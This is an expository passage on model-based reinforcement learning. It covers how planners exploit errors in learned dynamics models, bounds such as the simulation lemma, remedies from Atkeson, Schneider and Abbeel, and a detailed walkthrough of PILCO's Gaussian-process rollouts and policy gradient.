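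An agent can save experience with a learned model without simulating anything. Doya (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space*, used one to turn a value function directly into actions:

$$a = a_{\max}\, \sigma\!\left( \frac{1}{c} \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\Big)^{\top} \nabla V(s) \right)$$

The gradient ∇V(s) points in the direction that raises the value fastest. The function f gives the state's rate of change, so ∂f/∂a describes how a push from the motor affects each part of the state. Multiplying the two shows which action moves the state towards higher values. The function σ keeps the result within the motor's limits, and a smaller c, the penalty on effort, makes the agent push harder. Doya compared this rule with an actor-critic, a model-free learner that works much like Dyna-AHC without planning.

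The harder of Doya's two tasks was to swing up and balance a simulated pole on a cart that could hit the end of its track. The rule based on the model needed about a third as many trials as the actor-critic to reach 100 successful swing-ups. Having to learn the effect of its motor, instead of knowing it exactly, made little difference to the agent's performance. Doya found the model easier to learn than the value function. The agent represented the value function as a weighted sum of 11,025 fixed functions and the model as a weighted sum of only 64, and it learned the weights.

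The task still took several hundred trials of up to 20 seconds each, or a few hours on a real machine. A model used this way helps the agent choose better actions given its current values, but the agent has to learn those values from real experience. Schaal's basic learner also spent most of its time learning values.

Doya's agent knew the cost of effort but was not given the formula for the state's reward. On the pendulum task, Doya tried a reward of 1 near the upright position and 0 elsewhere, then a reward of 0 near upright and −1 elsewhere. Both express the same preference, but when the pendulum always started hanging straight down and the agent added no random movement, it succeeded only with the second. All values started at zero, so under the second reward untried states looked better than the agent's current one, the same optimism that drives exploration in R-MAX. Shifting the reward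 by a constant can therefore affect the number of trials as much as changing the algorithm.

### Dyna on a mobile robot

Weiser and Lima, in *An Integrated Learning, Planning and Reacting Algorithm Applied to a Real Mobile Robot*, ran Sutton's original form of Dyna on a wheeled robot one metre long. They divided the room into square cells two metres wide, large enough for the robot to turn around in, so that the algorithm could still use tables. The robot detected obstacles with sonar and estimated its position by counting the turns of its wheels. It performed 50 simulated steps for every real one.

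In the run Weiser and Lima report, the robot took 28 steps to reach the goal on the first trial, 19 on the second and 8 on the third, which was the shortest route. It physically moved only 16, 12 and 8 times, because the software blocked moves towards obstacles that the robot already knew about or could detect before setting off. They gave no results for the same robot without planning, so the experiment shows that Dyna can run on a real machine, but not how much it reduces driving. They simulated some of the obstacles to keep the robot away from hazards, such as stairs, that its sonar couldn't detect.

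Unlike Schaal's learner, this robot received a reward only when it reached the goal, and it wandered at random until then. Weiser and Lima also warned that a real robot may have difficulty detecting whether it has succeeded, while a simulated agent is given the correct reward. Bakker, Zhumatiy and colleagues later addressed slow exploration in *Quasi-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robots*. They added directed exploration and prioritized sweeping to a robot that trained its policy in the background while it explored.

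Small errors in the wheel measurements accumulated, so Weiser and Lima had to reset the robot's position every three or four trials. Without a reset, an obstacle could appear to have moved into the next cell, and the robot would add a wall to its model where the floor was clear.

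## How a policy comes to exploit its model's errors

When Weiser and Lima's robot recorded a wall where the floor was clear, the worst result was a detour. If a model instead records a gap where there is a wall, the policy learns to go through the gap, because that route looks shorter than any real one. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which a simulated agent reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7 by passing through a wall. A Dyna agent corrects the error in its model once it hits the wall. An agent that finishes training its policy on the model before trying the policy in the real environment discovers the error later, and a physical machine may crash on its first real trial.

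The underlying problem is model bias. McAllister and Rasmussen point out in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) that the less data an agent has, the more models could explain it, so the methods that need the least real experience are the most prone to model bias. This bias becomes *model exploitation* when optimisation selects policies that score well because the model is wrong about them.

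### Picking the best-looking policy

Suppose an agent compares 100 policies that are all truly worth 0. The model's errors in their values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the model is right on average. The agent picks the policy with the highest predicted value. That prediction will be about 2.5 on average, but the policy will earn 0. With 10,000 policies, the average prediction for the chosen policy rises to about 3.9. The maximum in the Q-learning update overestimates values for the same reason.

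Policies usually differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest predicted value among the 100 policies is about 3.5, and the true value of that policy is about 1.8. Choosing with the model still helps, but half of the apparent gain is error. Similar policies tend to share errors, so 100 of them give fewer chances of a large overestimate than this calculation assumes, but an optimiser can try far more than 100.

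High average accuracy does little to stop a policy from exploiting a model's errors. If one of the 188 entries in the model of Sutton's maze is wrong, the model is 99.5% accurate, but a false gap beside the goal could still divert most of the agent's routes through it. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may happen to avoid the errors of an inaccurate one. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) warns that better average accuracy does not prevent catastrophic failures at the points an optimiser chooses.

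### Predictions built on predictions

In a rollout, each prediction is the input to the next, so errors can grow. Let e be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If dₜ is the distance between the predicted and real states after t steps, then dₜ₊₁ is at most L × dₜ + e. Starting from the correct state, this gives

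$$d_n \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) = e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

| Growth factor L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5e | 9.9e |
| 1 | 10e | 50e |
| 1.1 | 16e | 1,164e |

(When L is 1, the sum is simply n × e.)

How fast a model's errors grow during a rollout depends on the policy as well as the system. Suppose a system follows x′ = 2x + a, and its model is off by e at every step. If the agent carries out a fixed list of actions, each step doubles the existing error and adds e, so the error reaches 1,023e after ten steps. If the agent follows the policy a = −1.5x, each step halves the existing error before adding e, so the error never exceeds 2e. Long rollouts are therefore least reliable early in learning, when the policy can't yet stabilise the system.

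As a model's errors compound, it may overestimate or underestimate a policy's return. Choosing policies by their predicted return then favours the ones it overestimates. An agent can limit this problem by predicting only a short way ahead and replanning from the real state after each step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns for such an agent on a simulated swing-up task, and suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning are the likely reasons. It measured these differences on only one task and cautions that models of other environments may be less accurate.

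### Confident guesses away from the data

Suppose a push of 1 newton moved a cart 1 centimetre and a push of 2 newtons moved it 2 centimetres. The rules "distance = force" and "distance = force + (force − 1) × (force − 2)" both fit these observations exactly. For a push of 1.5 newtons, they predict 1.5 and 1.25 centimetres, but for a push of 10 newtons, they predict 10 and 82. An agent that has fitted only the second rule predicts 82 centimetres, with no sign that the data hardly supports this prediction.

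In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) object to planning with a single deterministic model mainly because its predictions become "essentially arbitrary" when a rollout leaves the training data, but the agent treats them as certain. Optimisation makes rollouts more likely to leave the data, because a policy often has to visit new states to improve on past behaviour. The model's errors are also largest in those states, so policy selection has more error to exploit.

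### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in their analysis of E³, bounds how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the world. Lobel and Parr (2024) give the standard form, for rewards between 0 and 1, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward. Let ε_T be the largest transition error in L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each next state. For a fixed policy, P and R are the true transition probabilities and rewards, and V is the true value function. Hats mark the model's versions. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

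$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \big[R(s) - \hat R(s)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s,s') - \hat P(s,s')\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s,s')\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

Each part has a limit:

- The reward error is at most ε_R.
- A transition error of ε_T means that the model has moved at most ε_T/2 of the probability to the wrong states. True values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the result by at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)).
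- The last part is γ times an average of the same value error at the next step. If Δ is the largest value error in any state, it is at most γΔ.

Adding these and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

$$\Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose the rewards are exactly right, γ is 0.99 and ε_T is 0.01, so the model misplaces at most half a percent of the probability at each step. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, for values that can't exceed 100. With γ at 0.9, the bound for the same model is 0.45, for values that can't exceed 10. Looking ten times further ahead therefore raises the bound from 4.5% of the maximum value to 49.5%.

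The lemma describes a worst case, and the usual derivation exaggerates even that. It counts a fresh half percent of misplaced probability at every step, without noticing that some of it has already gone astray. With ε_T at 0.03, the bound is 148.5, which is more than any policy could earn. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, and obtained

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}$$

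For the original numbers, the bound is 33.1 instead of 49.5. No smaller bound is possible under the same assumptions, because one simple system reaches it. In that system, an agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but its model predicts a 0.5% chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. The true value is 100 and the predicted value is 66.9. Most model errors do less harm than this, because they partly cancel or confuse states of similar value.

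An exact version of the lemma shows which errors matter. When the model's rewards are correct, the model overestimates a policy's value by γ/(1 − γ) times the average amount by which it overestimates the value of the next state, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in the *real world*. Errors therefore have no effect if they occur where the policy never goes, or if they only confuse states with the same predicted value.

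The lemma is therefore hard to use as a safety check. The bound on transition error has to hold everywhere the policy goes, but an agent can measure the error only on data it has already collected. Changing the policy changes which states it visits, so a small average error on past data does not show that the bound holds.

The policy that is best in the model can also fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model's estimate may be up to Δ too low for the truly best policy and up to Δ too high for the chosen one. In the example, the possible loss is about 66 out of 100. Optimisation exploits the second error because it favours policies whose value the model overestimates.

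### Ranking policies with an imperfect model

A model can predict the wrong values and still rank policies correctly, which is all an agent needs to choose between them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists if the agent can adjust its action probabilities continuously. The exceptions are models that rank every policy correctly or give all policies the same value.

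The proof compares the direction in which a small policy change raises the true value with the direction that raises the value the model predicts. Unless the two directions agree everywhere, some change raises the predicted value but lowers the true one. The same argument holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

The theorem doesn't show that an optimiser will find such a pair, or that the reversal will be large enough to matter. The paper therefore also asks when a model can rule out reversals larger than some tolerance ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, and δ equal to half the largest L1 transition error, the longest safe horizon is

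$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

where the horizon means 1/(1 − γ). In the earlier example, δ is 0.005. To rule out reversals of more than 1 point, the agent can look about 15 steps ahead. At a horizon of 100 steps, the guarantee rules out only reversals of more than about 33 points. A simpler and slightly stricter rule keeps the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is about 14 steps here. These results cover finite sets of states and actions, and δ is again the largest error anywhere, which an agent rarely knows.

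### Atkeson's robot and the plan that broke the rules

Researchers ran into these problems on robots long before "model exploitation" became a standard phrase. *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Atkeson, 1997) describes teaching a robot arm with seven joints to swing up a pendulum held in its hand. Two cameras recorded a person doing the task, and the robot copied the person's hand movement. The pendulum rose less than halfway because the robot's hand affected it differently than the person's did.

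Atkeson then used locally weighted regression to build a model from the robot's own attempts, and tried to plan with *differential dynamic programming*. This method simulates the current policy forward through the model. It then works backwards along the path, using the model's derivatives to estimate nearby values and improve the policy, and repeats. It worked with parametric models, but with the locally weighted model it failed completely, for several reasons:

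- It has to start from a path that obeys the model, and such a path was often hard to find.
- The forward simulation often blew up if the model was inaccurate, or if the system was unstable and the policy didn't yet stabilise it.
- The derivatives were often very inaccurate early in learning, which led to bad value estimates and ineffective policies.

Atkeson's solution was to let the plan disagree with the model, at a price. The planner chose the states xₖ and actions uₖ separately and minimised

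$$\sum_k \Big[ C(x_k, u_k) + \lambda\, \big| x_{k+1} - f(x_k, u_k) \big|^2 \Big]$$

Here C is the cost of one step and f is the model's prediction. If the plan puts the pendulum 0.1 units from where the model predicts, the penalty is 1 when λ is 100 and 1,000 when λ is 100,000. Any λ in that range worked about equally well. When λ was zero, learning failed because the model had no influence on the plan. When λ was too high, planning failed because the plan had to follow the model too closely.

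The first trial was the imitation. On the second, the robot got the pendulum a little higher, and on the third it swung the pendulum all the way up. It learned balancing separately. The new planner produced only a path, whereas differential dynamic programming would also have produced a value function and a policy for correcting disturbances.

Atkeson concluded that planners amplify modelling errors, partly because derivatives magnify noise and partly because planning "seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost". The penalty directly addresses the first problem, since the planner no longer has to run an unstable simulation or differentiate along it. How it prevents the second is less clear, because a plan that can depart from the model's predictions has more ways to reduce its apparent cost. The cost function probably helped, because it penalised departures from the person's demonstration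 and so kept the plan near a movement that had worked for a person.

Collecting enough data for an accurate model was not a practical alternative. A full model of the arm would have had 21 inputs, and Atkeson argued that modeling even the region around one successful movement would take more data than a few trials could provide.

### Averaging over plausible models

Another early remedy was to plan with the model's uncertainty as well as its best guess. In 1997, Schneider, in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, applied this to a simulated cart that had to carry an upright pole to a new position quickly, without dropping it even during learning. He used a Bayesian form of locally weighted regression, which predicts a range of possible next states that widens where data is scarce. Each backup then averaged over that range:

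$$V(x) = \min_u \Big[ C(x,u) + \mathbb{E}\, V(x') \Big]$$

V is the expected cost from a state. Dropping the pole had a cost of 1,000,000, so a 1% chance of dropping it added 10,000 to the expected cost. The policy therefore avoided actions whose results were too uncertain.

| Controller | Data points | Cost from 17 units away |
|---|---|---|
| Linear controller | 20 | Dropped the pole |
| Planning with the best guess only | 50 | Dropped the pole |
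| Planning with uncertainty, trial 1 | 50 | 12,393 |
| Planning with uncertainty, trial 2 | 221 | 7,114 |
| Planning with uncertainty, trial 3 | 272 | 6,270 |

The two planners started with the same 50 data points. The planner that used only its model's best guess moved the cart safely from 12 units away but crashed from further out, because its best path took the pole to angles and speeds far from the data. The cautious planner kept the pole within about 7 degrees of upright on its first trial and overshot the target rather than brake hard. It became more aggressive as it gathered data, but never dropped the pole.

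This caution is the opposite of R-MAX's optimism. Optimism is a poor rule for a machine that can break, but Schneider expected less cautious methods to do better where there is no risk of disaster.

Schneider's backup treats the model's error as a new random draw at every step, which he acknowledged is wrong. If the model underestimates friction now, it will probably do so at the next step too. Suppose the error in each of 100 steps has a standard deviation of 1. The total error then has a standard deviation of 10 if the errors are independent, but 100 if the same error persists throughout. Treating errors as independent can therefore make an agent too confident about long rollouts.

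One way to avoid this is to score each policy on several complete models, keeping the same model for a whole rollout. In *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, Bagnell and Schneider (2001) searched for controllers that performed well across a distribution of models, instead of only in the most likely one. They tested the resulting controller on a real helicopter and found it robust. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) later credited them with achieving sustained autonomous hover.

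Averaging scores over several models also weakens the selection of errors. If the agent scores each of the 100 worthless policies on ten models with independent errors, the best average is about 0.8 instead of 2.5. But models fitted to the same data share many of their errors, and averaging can't remove shared errors. The same limit applies to later neural-network methods, which often train an ensemble of models.

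### Correcting the model with real trials

Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006), in *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, kept a crude model and corrected it along the path that the real system had just taken. After a trial, the agent calculates how far the model was off at each time step:

$$b_t = s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t)$$

The method adds a correction, bₜ, to the model's prediction for each time step t. If the model predicted that a car would move 1 metre in step 7 and it moved 0.8 metres, the correction for that step is −0.2 metres. The corrected model then reproduces the whole trial exactly. The agent uses it to work out how a small change to the policy would alter the path, tries the new policy on the real system, and calculates new corrections.

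The real trial measures how well the current policy performs, so the model only has to predict which changes would improve it. A rough model may be good enough for this. In Abbeel and colleagues' experiments, a crude model and a small number of real trials were enough for near-optimal performance. Corrections tied to particular time steps are most useful when trials start in the same place and unfold in much the same way. They give little information about a policy that takes a very different path.

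### When better prediction doesn't give a better policy

These remedies change how an agent uses its model. Training a more accurate model is another option, but an agent with a more accurate model does not always earn more reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem *objective mismatch* in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The agent uses its model to earn reward but trains it only to predict the next state.

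"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" trained 1,000 neural-network models of a cart and pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. It compared each model's likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicts observed transitions, with the reward an agent earned by planning with it. Higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to go with higher reward, but there was no clear trend for data that covered the whole state space. This fits the exact form of the simulation lemma, in which only model errors along the policy's own path matter.

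Lambert and colleagues also searched for a model that predicts well but is bad for control. They started with a cart-pole model that gave a reward of 176 when used for control, and adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a bad model can be very close to a good one and have just as good a likelihood, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models.

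As a partial remedy, they gave transitions near the best path more weight in training. This helped when the training set was small, but performance fell if all the data lay too close to the path, because the agent then couldn't recover from small deviations. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance. Eysenbach and colleagues instead trained the model and the policy on a single objective. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, the model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's transitions don't look real. In their survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wei, Lambert and colleagues sort the proposed solutions into related families and consider the best way to train a model still unresolved.

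Recent experiments have found the same mismatch in models that predict a compressed representation of images. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of one such model, LeWorldModel, on a navigation task. Versions with lower one-step error were better at reaching nearby goals, but the most accurate version was the worst of the three at reaching distant ones. The versions also differed in how much past context they used, so accuracy may not be the cause. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title for the same broad class of models.

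However, poor plans aren't always caused by errors in the model. In the LeWorldModel experiments, planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributed this gap to the objective that the planner was optimising and concluded that closing it required no changes to the model.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) found a similar separation between prediction accuracy and task success in language-model agents that learn to predict their next observation in text-based tasks. Training on mismatched observations instead of the correct ones lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6%, but changed the first-attempt success rate by less than 3 percentage points. The experiment tests prediction as a form of training rather than planning with a model, so it is only indirect evidence about model exploitation.

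Bhamidipaty and colleagues tried to repair models specifically where a policy might exploit them. Their method, RENEW, generates pairs of short rollouts from states where several models disagree, then collects judgments of which rollout looks more physically realistic. Judging task performance instead could reward an agent that walks through a wall. RENEW uses the realism judgments to adjust the dynamics model itself.

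In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correct transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. With starting states chosen at random, the share reached 93.2%. A maze of that size with four moves per cell has 400 transitions, so about 11 would still be wrong at 97.2% accuracy. In the main tests, a program that knew the true dynamics made the comparisons, so human judges might do worse. Each comparison also carries little information. A model learned from comparisons alone needed about a million of them to match one learned from 1,000 observed transitions. The repair results measure accuracy and uncertainty, not the reward a policy earns afterwards.

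## How PILCO learns a model and trains a policy on it

PILCO, short for "probabilistic inference for learning control", plans with a probability distribution over dynamics models instead of a single best guess. Where there is little data, the distribution includes models that make very different predictions, and a policy has to do well on average across them. This reduces model exploitation, because an error in one plausible model no longer determines a policy's estimated performance.

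### The outer loop

Deisenroth and Rasmussen alternate between short real trials and long periods of computation:

1. Choose the policy's parameters at random. Apply random actions to the system for one trial and record every transition.
2. Fit the dynamics model to all the transitions recorded so far.
3. Use the model to predict how the system would behave under the current policy, and calculate the expected cost and its gradient.
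4. Adjust the policy's parameters to lower the expected cost, and repeat step 3 until the cost stops falling.
5. Run the new policy on the real system for one trial and record the transitions.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the policy already performs the task.

Only steps 1 and 5 use the real system. In the simulated version of the cart-pole task, where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, a trial lasts 2.5 seconds and the policy chooses a new force every 0.1 seconds. Each trial therefore adds just 25 transitions to the data.

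The quantity that step 4 lowers is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[c(x_t)\big]$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, T is the horizon, and c(xₜ) is the cost of being in state xₜ, which works like a negative reward.

Dyna also learns a model and trains on its predictions, but a Dyna agent learns directly from each real step as well, updating its values while it acts. PILCO keeps its policy fixed during a trial and learns only after the trial ends. Real transitions affect the policy only through the model. PILCO evaluates a policy by predicting a whole trial from the starting state and adding up the expected costs, so it doesn't need a value function to estimate how good every other state is.

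In 2004, before PILCO, Carl Rasmussen and Malte Kuss learned a Gaussian process model of the dynamics from random movements, then used it to compute a value function for the whole state space. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen give the fullest account of PILCO in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015). They object that value functions often have sudden jumps, so representing them accurately takes many data points, and the number becomes impractical when the state has many variables. Deisenroth and Rasmussen add that learning the model from random movements uses data inefficiently. PILCO collects most of its data by running its latest policy, so the data comes from states that the policy reaches.

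This choice of data also helps to correct model exploitation. If a policy relies on an error in the model, the next real trial may go badly, but it collects data where the model is wrong, so the error can be corrected after one bad trial. As in Dyna, an error that makes a good route look bad can last much longer. PILCO's policy search also finds only a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters would improve the policy but a very different policy might be better. Dyna-Q with a table avoids this drawback.

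In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Gaussian Processes*, the thesis that introduced PILCO, Deisenroth (2010) started with a short horizon and extended it by 25% whenever the expected cost at the end fell below 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Early in learning, the later part of a long trial is close to random and provides little information about how to do the task. A policy that works over the short horizon is then a good starting point for the policy search over the longer one. Deisenroth found extending the horizon gradually helpful but not essential.

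### A distribution over functions

A normal, or Gaussian, distribution gives a mean and a variance for one unknown number. A Gaussian process (GP) does this for the value of an unknown function at every input, and also gives a covariance for every pair of inputs. The covariance comes from a formula called a *kernel*. PILCO uses the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(z, z') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(z_i - z'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big)$$

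Each input z contains a state and an action. The signal variance σ_f² sets how far the function typically varies from its mean. Each length-scale ℓᵢ sets how far apart two inputs must be along one variable before their function values are nearly uncorrelated. If ℓ is 1, function values have a correlation of 0.61 when their inputs are one unit apart and 0.01 when they are three units apart.

PILCO learns to predict the *change* in the state, Δ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ, using a separate GP for each state variable. Predicting the change matters most away from the data, where the GP's mean prediction returns to zero. Suppose a cart is 5 metres from the origin, in a region it has never visited. A GP trained to predict the next position would put the cart at the origin a tenth of a second later. A GP trained on changes would predict that the cart stays where it is, which is a much better guess. Deisenroth adds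 that changes tend to vary less than the states themselves, which can make them easier to learn.

Given n recorded transitions, the predicted change at a new input z\* has mean and variance

$$m(z_*) = k_*^{\top}(K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(z_*) = k(z_*, z_*) - k_*^{\top}(K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Here y lists the observed changes in one state variable, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, and k\* holds those between the recorded inputs and the new one. The noise variance σ_w² measures randomness in the system itself. The first term of v is the uncertainty before seeing any data, and the second is how much the data reduces it.

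Take a one-dimensional case with a single observation, a change of 1 at input 0. The kernel has unit variance and unit length-scale, and the noise variance is 0.01. At input 1, the kernel value is 0.61, so

$$m(1) = \frac{0.61 \times 1}{1.01} = 0.60, \qquad v(1) = 1 - \frac{0.61^2}{1.01} = 0.64$$

(with the kernel value unrounded). The observation still has a strong influence one unit away, but it removes only about a third of the uncertainty there. At input 3, the mean is 0.01 and the variance is 1.00, almost the same as with no data. A second observation of 1, at input 2, would lower the variance at input 1 from 0.64 to 0.36.

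The variance v measures only model uncertainty, which shrinks with more data. After ten observations at input 0, v(0) falls to 0.001, while the noise variance stays at 0.01. Model uncertainty can be large even in a deterministic system, so Deisenroth and Rasmussen recommend a probabilistic model there too when the data set is small.

Far from the data, locally weighted regression with a local linear fit extends the slope of the nearest points, however distant they are. A GP's predictions instead return to a mean of zero and a large variance because of its kernel.

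### Fitting the kernel

The length-scales, signal variance and noise variance also come from the data. PILCO chooses the values that make the observed changes most probable, by maximising

$$\log p(y) = -\frac{1}{2}\, y^{\top}(K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\log\big|K + \sigma_w^2 I\big| \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises flexibility, because a kernel that allows almost any pattern assigns little probability to the one in the data.

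Suppose two neighbouring inputs both gave a change of 1, with the signal and noise variances as before. A very long length-scale makes the two values nearly equal, while a very short one makes them unrelated, so these observations are about 12 times as probable under the long one. If the changes were 1 and −1 instead, they would be extremely improbable under the long length-scale. If an input variable has no effect, its length-scale can grow until the model effectively ignores it.

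PILCO then treats the chosen settings as certain. A full Bayesian treatment would average over all plausible settings, but this has no exact formula and requires a lot of sampling. Deisenroth acknowledges that he does "not follow the Bayesian path to the end". The remaining uncertainty is therefore only about which function is true *given* the kernel. If the kernel assumes the dynamics are smooth but the real system has a sudden jump, for example where a cart hits the end of its track, the model can be wrong and still predict a small variance.

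### Pushing a Gaussian through the model

The formulas for m and v require a known input, but only the first step of a rollout can have one. After that, the state is uncertain, and the action is too because it depends on the state. PILCO represents the state at each step by a Gaussian with mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ, and moves the whole distribution forward in four stages:

1. Calculate the distribution of actions that the policy would choose for these states.
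2. Combine states and actions into one joint Gaussian, including their covariance.
3. Calculate the distribution of the change Δ over all these inputs and all plausible functions.
4. Add the change to the current state to get the next distribution.

The third stage has no exact Gaussian answer. A curved function bends a Gaussian out of shape, and the result may be lopsided or have two peaks. PILCO calculates the exact mean and variance of this result, then replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This is called *moment matching*. For the squared-exponential kernel, the necessary integrals have exact formulas, so PILCO doesn't need to sample. In one dimension, with an input of mean μ and variance S, the mean change is

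$$\mu_\Delta = \sum_i \beta_i q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sqrt{1 + S/\ell^2}} \exp\Big(-\frac{(z_i - \mu)^2}{2(\ell^2 + S)}\Big)$$

where the weights βᵢ are the entries of (K + σ_w²I)⁻¹y. This is the ordinary GP mean with a lower and wider kernel. The more uncertain the input, the more the prediction blurs the differences between neighbouring points.

The variance of the change has three parts:

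$$\mathrm{Var}[\Delta] = \underbrace{\sigma_w^2}_{\text{system noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[v(z)]}_{\text{model uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z[m(z)]}_{\text{spread of the input}}$$

The first is the randomness that would remain with unlimited data. The second is the model uncertainty, averaged over the possible inputs. The third arises because different inputs lead to different changes, and it would be present even if the function were known exactly. The table applies this to the example with one observation of 1 at input 0, rounding each entry separately:

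| Input | Mean change | System noise | Model uncertainty | Spread of the input | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Mean 1, variance 1 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Exactly 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the model has data only at the average input. Most of the possible inputs lie some distance away, so the prediction is much less certain than in the row above.

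Deisenroth and colleagues also tried an approximation that ran five to ten times faster. It replaces the GP's mean function with a straight line through its value at the average input. But it measures model uncertainty only at the average input, so in the last row it would give a total variance of 0.02 instead of 0.51. They found that underestimating the variance made the policy search more likely to get stuck, and the problem often grew worse over a long horizon.

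The fourth stage combines the change with the current state:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \mu_\Delta, \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t + \Sigma_\Delta + \mathrm{cov}[x_t, \Delta] + \mathrm{cov}[\Delta, x_t]$$

The covariance terms allow the predicted uncertainty to shrink under a good policy. Suppose the state has a variance of 1 and the policy always moves it halfway to the target at zero, so that Δ = −0.5x. The change has a variance of 0.25, and its covariance with the state is −0.5. The next variance is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the standard deviation halves. Without the covariance terms, the predicted variance would rise to 1.25, and no policy could appear to reduce it.

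A Gaussian describes the predicted state poorly when a rollout could go two very different ways. If a pendulum is equally likely to be 90 degrees to the left or to the right, the matching Gaussian is centred on hanging straight down, where the pendulum never is. Deisenroth and colleagues saw a two-peaked distribution of this kind early in learning on a double pendulum. The policy search later removed the problem. Near the target, a wide distribution has a higher expected cost than a narrow one, so the search favoured policies that kept the possible trajectories together, and a Gaussian approximated these well.

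### The policy and its gradient

This calculation restricts the form of the policy, since PILCO must be able to compute the mean and variance of the actions for a Gaussian state. Deisenroth and colleagues used two forms. The first is linear, Ax + b, and is often enough to keep a system balanced. The second is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, each centred on a different state, and can represent a swing-up followed by balancing. For the cart and pole, they used 50 bumps. The state has five variables when the pole's angle is represented by its sine and cosine, so the policy has 305 parameters: 250 for the centres, 50 for the heights and 5 length-scales.

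Real motors have limits, so PILCO passes the output through a function that keeps it within them:

$$\pi(x) = a_{\max}\, \frac{9\sin(\tilde\pi(x)) + \sin(3\tilde\pi(x))}{8}$$

Here π̃ is the linear policy or the sum of bumps, and the fraction always lies between −1 and 1. The limits apply in the model as well as on the machine, because otherwise the policy search could choose a swing-up that needs more force than the motor can supply. Deisenroth's thesis used a plain sine for the same purpose. Unlike the usual S-shaped curves, a sine reaches its maximum at a finite input, so the policy can apply full force without extreme parameter values.

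Every calculation from the policy's parameters to the expected cost is differentiable, so the chain rule gives an exact gradient of the approximate cost. For the expected cost at step t,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[c(x_t)]}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[c(x_t)]}{\partial \mu_t}\frac{d\mu_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[c(x_t)]}{\partial \Sigma_t}\frac{d\Sigma_t}{d\theta}$$

The mean at step t depends on θ in two ways: through the distribution at the previous step, which earlier actions influenced, and directly through the latest action:

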